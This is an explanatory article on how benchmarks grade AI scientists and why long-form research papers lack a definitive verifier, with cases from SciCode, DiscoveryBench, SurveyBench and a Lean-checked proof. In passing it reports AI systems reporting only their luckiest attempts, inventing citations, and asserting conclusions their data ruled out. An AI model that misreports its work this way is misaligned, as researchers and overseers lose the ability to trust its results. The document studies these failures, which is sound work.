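# Benchmarks for automated scientific research and the difficulty of verifying long-form results

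## AI scientists and how their work is graded

An AI scientist is an AI system that carries out several connected stages of research, often all the way from a question to a written paper. It combines a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, with software that lets the model search for papers, write and run code, and read the results. Researchers call such a system an agent when the model, rather than a person, chooses the next step.

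Automated research predates language models. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to the "Robot Scientist" of 2004, which formed hypotheses about yeast genes, tested them and interpreted the results. In 2009 its successor, Adam, became the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. These systems logged their hypotheses in machine-readable form, so a person could trace every claim. Systems that run on language models have a much broader scope. The AI Scientist, which appeared in 2024, proposes ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes the paper, and a paper by its second version passed review at a conference workshop in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

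A finished manuscript is weak evidence of a discovery. Ding and colleagues list some flaws that a polished paper can hide: the new method may have beaten only a weak baseline, the run may not be repeatable, a citation may be invented, or the system may have made many attempts and reported the luckiest. Measuring how well these systems do research requires judging what they write, and such flaws make that difficult.

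### One run, from reading to revision

Suppose a researcher gives an AI scientist a broad topic, such as how language models handle long documents. The system first searches a database of papers, selects the ones that look relevant and writes short notes on what they measured and found.

The system then needs a research question. The model can draft far more candidates than it will use, compare them with the papers it has retrieved, and discard those that somebody has already answered or that would cost too much to test. Suppose it chooses to test whether a fact's position in a document affects whether a model uses it. In the planning stage, the system designs an experiment that puts the same fact at the beginning, middle or end of a long document, asks several models a question that only this fact answers, and compares how often they get it right.

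Next the system writes code that builds the documents, calls the models and saves their answers. If the code crashes, the system sends the error message back to the model, which edits the code and tries again. Once the code works, the system launches the full experiment, monitors it and restarts whatever fails. The code, data, logs and result files produced by this point make up the research record, which is distinct from the paper.

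In the analysis, the system computes the share of correct answers for each position, checks whether the differences are larger than chance would produce, and draws the figures. If a number looks odd, the system may go back to the code or even to the plan. Finally, it writes up the results. The AI Scientist ends with an automated review of its own draft, and a system can use the comments from such a review to revise the text or run another experiment.

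*The AI Scientist* reports separate counts of proposed ideas, completed experiments and compiled papers. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that these counts reveal different failures. For example, one system may propose many ideas but complete few experiments, while another completes its experiments but cannot write them up.

The field has no agreed list of research stages. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey, uses five, from reading the literature to reporting the results. It also grades systems on a scale of autonomy from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where ordinary research no longer needs them. The survey puts The AI Scientist only at L2, where AI does much of the work and people verify it. A system's level depends on who has to check the results, and automating many stages doesn't by itself remove the need for checking.

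### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare systems. It has five parts: a task, starting materials, a budget, an output and a grader.

MLE-bench, which Zhang and colleagues describe, tests machine-learning engineering. Each of its 75 tasks is a past competition from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. The agent receives the competition's description and data. In one standard set-up, it has 24 hours and a single graphics processor to produce a file of predictions. A program compares those predictions with answers the agent has never seen, then checks whether the score would have earned a medal in the original competition.

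Change one part and the score means something else. In that set-up o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached a medal in 16.9% of attempts. When the testers allowed eight attempts per competition and counted a success if any of them earned a medal, the figure rose to 34.1%. The model was no better at the work; it had more chances. (Both numbers are history by now, but the arithmetic applies to any model.)

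Human baselines also require careful reading. In RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The benchmark also reports a 32-hour human result, which is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts rather than the result of one 32-hour attempt.

The materials an agent starts with also affect what its score means. ResearchGym provides the working code of a published project with the new method removed, and the agent must devise its own. AIRS-Bench provides data and scoring scripts but no starter code for a solution. An agent may do well on ResearchGym without having to set up an experiment from scratch.

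Benchmarks also differ in how much of the research process they cover. Some test a single stage, such as finding the right papers or writing correct code. An end-to-end evaluation tests a connected run through the stages, which usually produces a long-form output, such as a paper or report, whose quality depends on many linked claims rather than one answer.

### The vocabulary of grading

The grader is where benchmarks of research differ most, and a handful of terms recur.

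A *verifier* is a procedure that decides whether an output is correct. For example, the software for Lean, a computer language for mathematics, checks every step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step fails. A *hidden test set* is data whose answers the benchmark's makers keep from the agent, as MLE-bench does with its Kaggle answers.

A *reference answer* is a known result that a grader compares the output with. The question about long documents comes from FIRE-Bench, a benchmark that uses reference answers and asks agents to rediscover published findings without seeing the original code or conclusions. The reference answer to that question is that models make better use of evidence at the beginning or end of their input than in the middle. The grader breaks the agent's conclusion into single claims, then measures how many agree with the published finding and how much of that finding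 they recover.

Often there is no single answer to compare a result with, so the benchmark's makers write a *rubric*, a list or tree of specific criteria. A grader judges each criterion separately and then combines the judgments into a score. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) notes in its review of earlier tests that PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate 20 recent machine-learning papers, uses this method. A criterion in such a rubric might read "the code trains both methods on the same data".

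A *model judge* is a language model that grades an output, with or without a rubric. MLR-Bench, which has 201 open-ended research tasks (tasks with no answer or metric fixed in advance), averages the assessments of two model judges. Like any grader, a model judge can be wrong, so careful benchmark makers test the judge too. PaperBench tests its judge separately from the agents.

Finally, *contamination* means that a benchmark's answers are in a model's training data or in material the model can look up. If the training data included the published study of long documents, an agent could state the right conclusion without running any experiment, and its score would measure recall.

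### Validity, novelty and significance

Readers want to know whether a research paper's claims hold, whether they are new and whether they matter. These qualities are usually called validity, novelty and significance, and a grade that blends them is hard to interpret.

The validity of the paper on long documents depends on whether the reported numbers came from the experiment it describes, whether the comparison was fair, and whether the conclusion follows. Its novelty depends on what other people had already published, which can't be checked by rerunning the code. The finding is already known, so a careful paper that reports it again would be valid but not novel. If a bug in the code had produced the opposite result, the paper would have been novel but false. A measurement can also be correct and original but of no use to anyone.

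Some evidence suggests that novelty and effectiveness don't always go together in practice either. MLRC-Bench asks agents to invent methods for seven research competitions, then measures how well the methods perform. Zhang and colleagues report almost no correlation (−0.06) between ratings of the methods' novelty and their measured performance, so a high novelty rating was no guide to whether a method worked. The ratings may still have been accurate, since a method can be original and useless.

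A research plan that nobody has carried out yet is judged on feasibility, meaning whether someone could actually do it, instead of validity. In a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues, reviewers compared 49 research ideas by AI with 49 by human experts, without knowing which were which. They rated the AI ideas as more novel and found no significant difference in feasibility. The humans were at a disadvantage, because each contributed only one idea, while the AI ideas were selected from a very large number of drafts.

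Validity, novelty and significance each require different evidence. A grader can check validity by rerunning the code or reading the research record. Checking novelty requires a literature search, which programs can help with. One method that Zhang and colleagues describe retrieves earlier papers and compares an idea with the ten closest; its verdicts matched those of experts on 81% of 32 test ideas. Significance is the hardest to assess, because experts can only estimate it when a paper appears, and it takes time to see whether other scientists build on the result.

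*AutoResearch AI* adds two more dimensions, reliability and provenance. Provenance is the link from a reported claim or number to the run or source that produced it. Both are probably best treated as aids to judging validity, because a claim is easier to believe if a second run gives the same result and if a reader can trace the claim to its origin.

### Why measurement matters now

AI companies intend to hand a growing share of AI research to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on September 6 that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If AI systems can do the research that improves AI, progress may speed up greatly. How soon that happens depends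 partly on how good their research is.

Safety decisions already depend on estimates of this kind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has set itself an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

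METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, mainly because of AI assistance. Cotra (2026) builds on this estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, where a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year if the acceleration compounds. But the estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. A forecast of automated research also needs to cover the many research tasks without clear answers.

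### Five ways of grading

Tests of AI scientists differ in who or what gives the grade. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) sorts earlier evaluations on this basis, with model judges at one end and human reviewers at the other. Adding the graders that need no judge, and proposals to change what a study leaves behind for a grader to inspect, gives five approaches:

1. In automatic scoring, a program checks the output with a test suite, a hidden test set or a proof checker.
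2. In comparison with published results, the agent works on a question that scientists have already answered, and the grader compares its findings with theirs.
3. In peer review, human experts or language models read the finished paper and judge it as they would a submission to a journal or conference.
4. In grading by the scientists who posed the question, the agent tackles the question of a paper that is not yet public, and that paper's authors assess the result.
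5. In structured records, the study takes the form of linked claims, evidence and methods that a program can query, so that a grader can follow each claim back to its support.

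## What existing benchmarks cover and what they leave out

Most benchmarks of automated research test a single stage of the work. A survey by Zhang and colleagues, which covers the literature up to May 2026, sorts benchmarks by six targets: literature synthesis, research ideas, executable work (code and data analysis), scholarly writing, peer review and end-to-end research. It also offers a scheme for deciding what a good score on a benchmark would show.

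### Five levels of claim

The scheme has five levels and is separate from the L0–L4 scale in *AutoResearch AI*, which ranks systems by autonomy. At level 1, surface plausibility, a grader checks only that the output looks and reads like a paper. At level 2, task correctness, the output has to pass specified checks on specified inputs. For the paper on how models use long documents, one check could be that the code computes the right accuracy for each position in the document. Level 3 requires evidence of how the agent reached its result, and somebody has to check that evidence against criteria, so storing a log is not enough. Level 4 ties the score to people, through what experts prefer, how well they do the same task, or whether the output helps them. Level 5 is a scientific contribution, an advance whose novelty, methods, results and validation all hold up by the standards of its field.

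Zhang and colleagues place most of their selected works at level 2. A few reach level 3, including the end-to-end part of AstaBench, a suite of science tasks. RE-Bench reaches level 4 because it includes a comparison with human experts. None reaches level 5, which the survey marks as a direction for future work. The claim that AI can do research is a level 5 claim, but it usually rests on level 2 evidence. The survey offers the levels as a guide to interpretation, not as a validated scale. A higher level doesn't always include the lower ones, since a careful comparison with experts (level 4) may show nothing about how an agent reached its answers (level 3).

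### Literature synthesis

Two good surveys of a field can cite different papers and organise them differently, which makes surveys hard to grade. *SurveyBench* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) grades machine-written surveys on 20 computer science topics in two ways. First, a model judge compares each one with a respected human survey and scores its content from 1 to 5, with the human survey fixed at 5. Second, a language model answers questions about the topic using only passages from the machine-written survey, and any answer those passages don't support scores zero.

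OpenAI's deep research agent had the highest content score of the four systems, 4.42 out of 5, but scored only 1.97 out of 10 on the topic questions. LLM×MapReduce-V2, a system specialised for writing surveys, scored lower on content (4.20) but higher on the questions (3.19). One question was how the tiles and pixels of a rendering method correspond to the way a graphics processor organises its work. The machine-written surveys contained almost no connections of this kind.

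The quiz is harsh, though. Its topic questions come from human surveys, and the researchers had told OpenAI's agent not to consult existing surveys, so a machine survey that covered different material equally well would also have failed. The content scores have a worse problem, which is that they can't measure quality well when everything gets nearly full marks. When the judge had no human survey to compare with, all four systems scored between 4.97 and 5.00, and the human surveys came last with 4.94. *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026) reports a milder version of the same split, with most scores for surface quality above 4.0 and scores for academic value generally below it.

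Those results mostly describe older models. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) provides a more current figure. It tests whether agents can reach the conclusions of systematic reviews in medicine and scores them by F1, which combines the share of an agent's stated facts that are right with the share of the review's facts that the agent recovers. On 185 reviews published between July 2025 and September 2026, the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.411 out of a possible 1. The best score when the benchmark first appeared was 0.337.

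Reading individual papers closely is a separate skill. *SciDocBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests it with 124 expert-written questions that require a model to find the evidence for a claim, check numbers or combine results across papers. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 62.6 out of 100. But the researchers had removed every question that four strong models all answered correctly, so the score measures performance on questions that are hard for models and is weak evidence of how well they handle everyday reading.

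### Research ideas

Zhang and colleagues describe AI Idea Bench, in which a system receives a topic and the papers that inspired a later "target" paper, then proposes a motivation and a plan for experiments. The benchmark has 3,495 target papers. Part of the score measures how closely the proposal matches the target, so a good idea that the target paper doesn't contain earns no credit in that part. The benchmark estimates feasibility from how often other scientists cite the papers connected with each step of the plan. Citations measure the influence of those papers, so a plan that combined five famous methods that don't work together could be rated highly feasible.

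IdeaBench, a biomedical benchmark, uses a model to rank a system's ideas against the idea in a published paper. IdeaBench reports that some incoherent ideas scored well.

Both benchmarks stop before the experimental stage, where most ideas fail. DeepScientist, a system that tries to improve on existing AI methods, produced about 5,000 ideas, implemented and tested about 1,100 of them, and made progress with 21. An idea score would have to be very accurate to identify those 21 in advance.

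### Executable work

Code and data analysis are the easiest stage of research to check, because a grader can run what the agent wrote. Scores can still easily be misleading, as three well-known benchmarks show.

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) turns research in five areas, including physics, chemistry and biology, into 80 coding problems. Scientists broke each problem into steps, and an agent solves a problem only if every step passes its tests. In 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 26.0% of steps right but solved 4.6% of problems. By mid-2026 the best models seemed to have stopped improving at around 60% of steps.

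Models' low scores on SciCode were mostly due to defects in the benchmark. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists found 263 defects in the 65 problems used for testing. Of these, 192 caused the tests to reject correct solutions, and most could be spotted only by someone who knew the relevant physics or mathematics. One problem involves a standard matrix calculation in which the sign of the last column is a matter of convention. The instructions didn't specify the sign, but the answer key accepted only one. After the corrections, twelve models that had solved between 9% and 27% of whole problems solved between 69% and 92%, and the model in first place fell to sixth.

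These scores come from runs in which the models received background notes written by experts. Without the notes, the three strongest models in a follow-up test solved between 52% and 66%. Even a perfect score would leave a large part of the work untested, because the scientists, not the agent, divided each problem into steps.

The second benchmark, *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), has 102 tasks taken from 44 published papers in four fields. The agent writes a complete program for each task. One score records whether the program runs and saves a file under the right name. Another records whether the output meets a standard specific to the task. For example, a model of drug toxicity has to reach a certain accuracy on data the agent hasn't seen, and an analysis of sleep recordings has to give the right times for falling asleep and waking. Without hints from experts, and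 counting the best of three attempts at each task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote programs that ran on 92.2% of tasks and met the standard on 32.4%. Most of its failures were therefore programs that finished normally but produced inadequate output, which a busy scientist could miss.

Later models did not do clearly better. OpenAI's o3 leads the *ScienceAgentBench* leaderboard kept by Princeton's HAL team, with 33.33% from a single run. The leaderboard's newest models date from August 2025, so it doesn't cover current ones. Defects in the benchmark may again explain some of the shortfall. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) lists 12 that the benchmark's makers have confirmed, including tasks that no program could solve. Twelve defects in 102 tasks can't account for a gap of 60 percentage points, but there may be others, since SciCode's problems also looked sound until specialists redid the science.

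*DiscoveryBench* (2024) grades findings rather than programs. An agent gets one or more datasets, a description of them and a goal, and must state a hypothesis. A model judge then compares the context (such as the population), the variables and the relationship between them with those in the published hypothesis. The score, from 0 to 100, multiplies the agreement on context by the average agreement on variables and relationship, so an error on any of the three lowers it.

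In one of the benchmark's controls, a model has to guess the hypothesis without seeing the data. Llama-3 scored 11.5 this way, almost as high as the 12.1 it scored when it could write and run code on the data. The data made a larger difference for GPT-4, which scored 4.7 without it and 16.3 with it. GPT-4o refused to guess and scored zero. Still, the wording of a task's goal can reveal much of the answer. In one task, the goal is to find how the effect of socioeconomic status on college completion compares between women and men, and the published finding is that the effect is stronger for women. The goal gives away the context and both variables, so a guesser only has to pick a direction.

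*GenoMAS* (2025) separates tasks whose questions give away the answer from those whose questions don't. A model that did no analysis scored about 70 on the nine tasks that gave away the answer and about 1.5 on the other eleven. An average over all 20 would mix reading comprehension with data analysis in unknown proportions. The highest DiscoveryBench score cited in *Agentics 2.0* (March 2026) was 33.7.

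Agents score much higher on newer tests of executable work. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* has 70 tasks from researchers' own workflows, and GPT-6 Astra completes 68.1% of them. On Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), a set of investigations of biological data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 81.11% in November. The older scores are therefore a poor guide to what agents can do now, though agents still mislead in the same ways.

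A model can also make correct predictions without explaining the observations. In *EurekaBench* (2026), agents look for the mechanism behind observations in six fields, from neuroscience to plasma physics. The grader checks how well the proposed mechanism predicts data and, separately, whether it yields the scientific insights experts expect. Agents beat the human scientists on prediction but fell well short of them on insight, a gap that measuring prediction alone would have missed.

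### Writing and reviewing

Writing benchmarks mostly test whether a text accurately reports its sources. GREP, another benchmark in Zhang and colleagues' survey, grades a paper's "related work" section, which compares the paper with earlier research. It checks whether the sources support each citation and, separately, whether the section has the emphasis its authors wanted. A section passes the first check only if every citation in it does. OpenAI's o3-mini passed that check 20% of the time, but the share of wrong citations could be much lower than 80%. For example, if a section had ten citations and each had an independent 85% chance of being right, the pass rate would also be about 20%.

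CiteBench has a model write the sentence or paragraph in which a paper cites others, then compares the result with the original. Some originals contain facts missing from the material the model receives. The model can't honestly reproduce those facts, but it would score higher if it made them up and happened to be right.

In peer-review benchmarks, the agent critiques existing papers. SPOT contains 83 papers with 91 errors that their authors have acknowledged, and it counts any other error the agent reports as a false alarm. When experts examined individual cases, they found that one of these false alarms was a real mistake in a unit that nobody had recorded.

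### What an agent has at the start

End-to-end tests join these stages, and their scores depend heavily on what the system is given at the start. The AI Scientist works from a template that contains working baseline code, plotting scripts and a layout for the paper. Completing a study therefore shows that it can vary an experiment somebody else set up.

ResearchGym gives agents a working repository to start from. The main agent had 12 hours and $10 for model calls. It beat, in one of 15 runs, the strongest baseline it could see, and it completed 26.5% of the subtasks on average. These results mostly measure whether the agent could invent and implement a better method.

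AIRS-Bench gives agents no starter code, so a low score is more ambiguous. The agent may have lacked a good idea or failed to get a model to train. On four of the 20 tasks, at least one result beat the best in the literature, although the models' training data may have included the solutions. This 4 in 20 isn't comparable to ResearchGym's 1 in 15, because the agents start from different points and AIRS-Bench's figure counts tasks on which any attempt succeeded, while ResearchGym's counts single runs.

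Some papers start with no data. CycleResearcher generates a full paper from a list of references and their abstracts, and it simulates the experimental results in its main evaluation. Reviewers can score such a paper, but only on its plan and writing.

### What the benchmarks leave out

The clearest omission is the choice of research question. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) compares earlier tests of hypothesis discovery and finds that they fix the question or the goal in advance. This makes scoring possible. In DiscoveryBench, for example, each goal has only one answer by design. But much of a scientist's skill lies in deciding what is worth investigating, and an agent that could answer any question might still choose trivial ones. Idea benchmarks test part of this skill, but they rarely follow the chosen idea through to a result, so a poor choice has no consequences for the agent.

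Benchmarks also rarely test whether an agent knows when the evidence is good enough. In most tasks the data can answer the question, and the agent knows it. Two benchmarks are exceptions. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes computational biology problems in which the agent has to judge, among other things, whether the data can support the question at all. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes analyses that should stop at a certain point because the data don't justify continuing. Experts read a sample of 32 reports from agents that had wrongly continued. In 17, the agent asserted a conclusion or recommended an action that the data ruled out. In the other 15, it had left out the invalid number or found an acceptable substitute, so the final report was better than the analysis behind it.

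Abandoning a failed approach is a related skill that benchmarks tend not to require, because their tasks come from published papers. A solution exists, so giving up on the task is always a mistake. DiscoveryBench spent up to 90 hours on a single dataset trying to reproduce published analyses and failed about 30% of the time, but those failures did not become tasks. Hu and colleagues likewise dropped one SciCode problem because its instructions allowed no unique answer. Dropping it was sensible, but a good researcher would have pointed out the flaw, and the original scoring gave no credit for doing so.

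An agent can still hit dead ends within a solvable task, but Zhang and colleagues note that the tasks in Curie, a benchmark of computational experiments, generally don't require an agent to revise its hypothesis repeatedly. This gap is unfortunate because *AutoResearch AI* lists difficulty rejecting weak directions as a persistent weakness of current systems.

Existing benchmarks also mostly leave out physical experiments. *AstaBench* (2025) points out that the kind of discovery DiscoveryBench tests starts after the data have been collected, and Zhang and colleagues leave autonomous laboratories outside their main coverage. An agent that analyses a finished dataset never has to notice that a reagent has gone off or that an instrument has drifted. Tests in a real laboratory are possible, and OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* reports one in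 which GPT-5 proposed changes that made a standard procedure for copying DNA 79 times as efficient. The result is strong, but it covers one procedure with an easily measured outcome. OpenAI adds that progress has so far been most visible in fields where people can check ideas without physical experiments.

Finally, existing benchmarks leave out whole fields. Zhang and colleagues call their own coverage uneven because so many available benchmarks are about computer science and machine learning. All 20 of SurveyBench's topics, for instance, come from computer science. Many life science evaluations cover only a narrow area or an isolated skill, according to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026). Success in one field doesn't always carry over to another. In Terminal-Bench's first published results for Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 31.4% of the tasks in the mathematical sciences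 and 14.8% of those in engineering.

This gap is narrowing faster than the others. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) gives agents six research campaigns in biology, chemistry and materials science. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 72% of its trials, but its success rate varied considerably between campaigns. It succeeded in all three attempts at the campaign on nucleases (enzymes that cut DNA or RNA), but in only one of three at the one on coercivity (a magnet's resistance to losing its magnetisation).

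## Why a finished research paper has no definitive verifier

A benchmark that covered every stage of research in every field would still have to grade the finished paper, and no known procedure can settle whether that paper is good. The reasons are easiest to see by comparing it with a piece of research that does have a verifier.

### A proof that a computer can check

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any referee could read, yet by the next day mathematicians knew that it was correct.

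The Lean and Mathlib communities' certificate, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), rests on four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Mathlib statement. Several proof checkers confirmed that every step follows Lean's rules.

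The last check depends on the kernel, a small program that every Lean proof has to pass. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that any program can have bugs, so Lean's developers recommend also running important proofs through several independently written checkers. Breitner had just built a checker that is itself proved never to accept a false result, and it accepted this proof. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files separately and found that the theorems assume only Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

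Nobody had to understand the proof to do any of this. Rubinstein's guide for human readers was still a draft on November 22. The 265-page guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements and does not fully prove any of them.

People are still needed for one step, deciding whether the formal statement means what it should. The Lean blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, and only somebody who knows the real theorem can spot the mistake.

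Such mismatches can be hard to find. A recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met no one who claimed to have checked all the important ones. In October OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Even a completely reliable proof checker can therefore verify a different statement from the one readers care about.

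### What an empirical paper lacks

Suppose the paper on long documents concludes that language models use a fact less reliably when it is in the middle of a document. This claim has no formal statement. It doesn't specify which models it covers, how long a document has to be, or what counts as using a fact. An exact version might say that one named model scores at least five points lower on 1,000 particular documents when the fact is in the middle. A program could check that, but most readers would care about the general claim rather than those 1,000 documents.

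The paper also lacks fixed rules of inference like Lean's, which determine when one statement follows from others. No such rules determine when a drop in accuracy shows that models use a fact less reliably, because that depends on whether the experiment was a fair test. Statistics provides rules for some steps, such as calculating how often chance alone would produce so large a gap, but these rely on assumptions that the calculation can't confirm, such as that the documents are independent samples. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) similarly contrasts Lean, where the kernel settles whether a result is proved, with work outside it, where "supported" is only an author's assertion, which a reviewer can contest.

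A grader can sometimes work without rules if the task has a single reference answer, as in DiscoveryBench. The proof checker Lean needs no reference answer because its rules let it accept any valid formal proof. An empirical paper has neither a single correct version nor rules that would identify all the acceptable ones.

### Good papers that disagree

Competent researchers can reach very different answers to the same question. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes three large experiments that showed this. In one, 29 teams tested the same hypothesis on the same soccer data and disagreed about the size of the effect and its statistical significance. In another, 73 teams tested a hypothesis about social policy and disagreed even about the direction of the effect. In the third, 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses, and the variation between teams' results was about as large as the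 statistical uncertainty within a single analysis.

Some of these teams surely made mistakes, but careful teams can also disagree, because for many empirical questions no one choice of variables and statistical model is best.

*ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes an experiment by Bertran and colleagues in which AI agents tested the same hypothesis on the same dataset, and their conclusions varied about as much as those of human teams. An AI reviewer judged 86% of the reports methodologically sound, but even among these, the results depended on the agent's model and persona. A grader that checks each paper separately could therefore pass two papers that contradict each other. Passing both might be right, since both analyses may be defensible, but then a pass can't mean that the conclusion is true.

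Novelty and significance are also hard to verify, because the relevant facts lie largely outside the paper. Lean can certify that a proof is correct, but not that it is new or important. Mathematicians know that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would matter because they have wanted one for more than 160 years, but most results don't answer such a long-standing question. Ma calls both qualities partly social judgments, although a reviewer who knows the field can often form a first impression from the abstract and a figure.

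The significance of a result can also take years to become clear, which is too long for a benchmark that has to return a score within a month. *Boundlessness Overtaking Benchmarks*, an essay on evaluating AI scientists, points out that even a wrong answer can be useful if it refutes a hypothesis or prompts further work.

### What the text leaves out

Validity looks more tractable, since it concerns the link between a paper's claims and its own evidence. But the text may not contain everything that the link depends on. Here is the argument of the long-document paper, with invented numbers:

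- Claim: language models use a fact less reliably when it is in the middle of a long document.
- Evidence: the models answered correctly 90% of the time when the fact was at the beginning or end, and 72% of the time when it was in the middle.
- Hidden assumption: the models received the whole of every document.
- Limitation: all the documents were encyclopedia articles.

A paper's claim appears in the abstract, the evidence in the results section and the limitation near the end. The researchers left out the assumption because they thought it was too obvious to mention.

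Now suppose that the software cut text from the middle of documents that were too long, which removed the fact from a fifth of the "middle" documents. If the models never guessed correctly without the fact, and still answered 90% of the remaining questions correctly, their overall score would be 90% of 80%, or 72%. The software would then account for the entire gap, and the experiment would provide no evidence for the claim, even though the paper reported its numbers accurately.

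The limitation causes a milder problem. The evidence is still valid, but only for encyclopedia articles, and someone who reads only the abstract won't know that.

A checklist would catch some omissions of this kind, but probably not all. Bertran and colleagues used a fixed list of categories to sort the choices in their agents' analyses, and about a third of the 1,120 items they recovered didn't fit any category. In one example, a choice that the list didn't cover changed the conclusion.

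Checking a paper sentence by sentence measures its accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the main conclusions are sound. Kosmos is an AI scientist that takes a research objective and a dataset and produces a report. Its developers had experts check 102 claims from three of its reports, and the experts found 79.4% of them accurate. If a conclusion needs five such claims to be true, and each has an independent 79.4% chance, all five will be true only about 32% of the time. If any one of the five is enough, the conclusion almost certainly holds. A grader therefore has to know how each conclusion depends on the claims.

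Ma argues that writing a paper discards this information. An author starts with something like a graph, in which claims, evidence and assumptions are points and the links between them show what supports what. The author then turns the graph into a sequence of sentences, ordered to tell a clear story. A word like "therefore" replaces a link. A limitation gets its own paragraph instead of being attached to each claim it weakens, and the author leaves out the most obvious assumptions.

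Every reader who wants to check the argument has to rebuild the graph, even though the author has already worked it out. The reader must find the main claim, which may differ slightly between the abstract and the conclusion, trace its evidence through figures and appendices, and guess at unstated assumptions before testing whether the links hold. Ma proposes that authors publish the graph alongside the paper, as a "blueprint". With machine-written papers, the system may also have produced fluent text without ever working out the argument, so the reader may be trying to recover a structure that never existed.

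### The cost of checking

Ma also argues that writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and a lot of time, which deterred at least some careless or dishonest work before any reviewer saw it. AI has made papers much easier to write, but it has not made checking them easier to the same degree. A field can keep up only while the total effort of checking its papers stays within its reviewers' capacity. Beyond that point, Ma expects "epistemic pollution", in which the literature fills with papers that look sound but that nobody can rely on.

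There is good evidence that the number of papers is rising quickly. Monthly submissions to arXiv, the largest site where researchers post papers before peer review, roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or more than one for every five papers. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month. Boboris (2026) announced the policy in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calling it a stopgap and attributing part of the increase to AI tools.

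The cap did not reverse the trend. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). These figures show strain at a site whose moderators only screen papers, which takes far less time than checking them properly. They don't prove that the average paper has become worse, since AI also helps good researchers write faster.

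The evidence that checking is still difficult is weaker. Ma relies largely on benchmarks from 2025 in which AI systems were poor at finding serious errors in papers or judging whether a study could be reproduced. Models have improved a lot since then. It's plausible that checking is still falling behind, but those results can't show by how much.

The cost argument also applies more to journals than to benchmarks. A journal has to handle every submission it receives, but a benchmark's makers choose how many papers to grade and could pay experts to spend a week on each. Even so, paying more would not make the experts agree or supply an assumption that a paper left out.

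### Ranking systems and judging single answers

Most benchmarks of long-form output use a model judge to keep costs down, then compare its verdicts with human experts'. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) examined how much this comparison shows, using ScholarQA-CS2, the part of AstaBench in which systems answer real questions about computer science with long, cited reports. The ScholarQA-CS2 judge averages four scores: how many of the necessary points a report covers, how much of the report is relevant, how many of its claims are fully supported by their citations, and how many of its citations support the claims they accompany.

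Experts ranked reports from six systems by overall quality, three reports at a time, which gave 600 pairwise comparisons. A rank correlation measured how well the judge's ordering matched the experts', with 1 meaning the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. The correlation was 0.40 when systems were ranked by their average scores over many reports, but only 0.25 for individual reports. Restricting the data to cases where the experts agreed with one another raised these figures to 0.60 and 0.36.

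Such a gap is expected if some of the judge's errors are random, because overrating some reports and underrating others tends to cancel out over many reports. Consistent errors don't cancel out, and the judge repeatedly rated reports by one system, Elicit, higher than the experts did. Leaving Elicit out raised the agreement between the system rankings from 0.40 to 0.70. (The researchers suspect that their own reformatting of Elicit's reports lowered the experts' opinion of them.) With only six systems to rank, one unusual system makes a large difference, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

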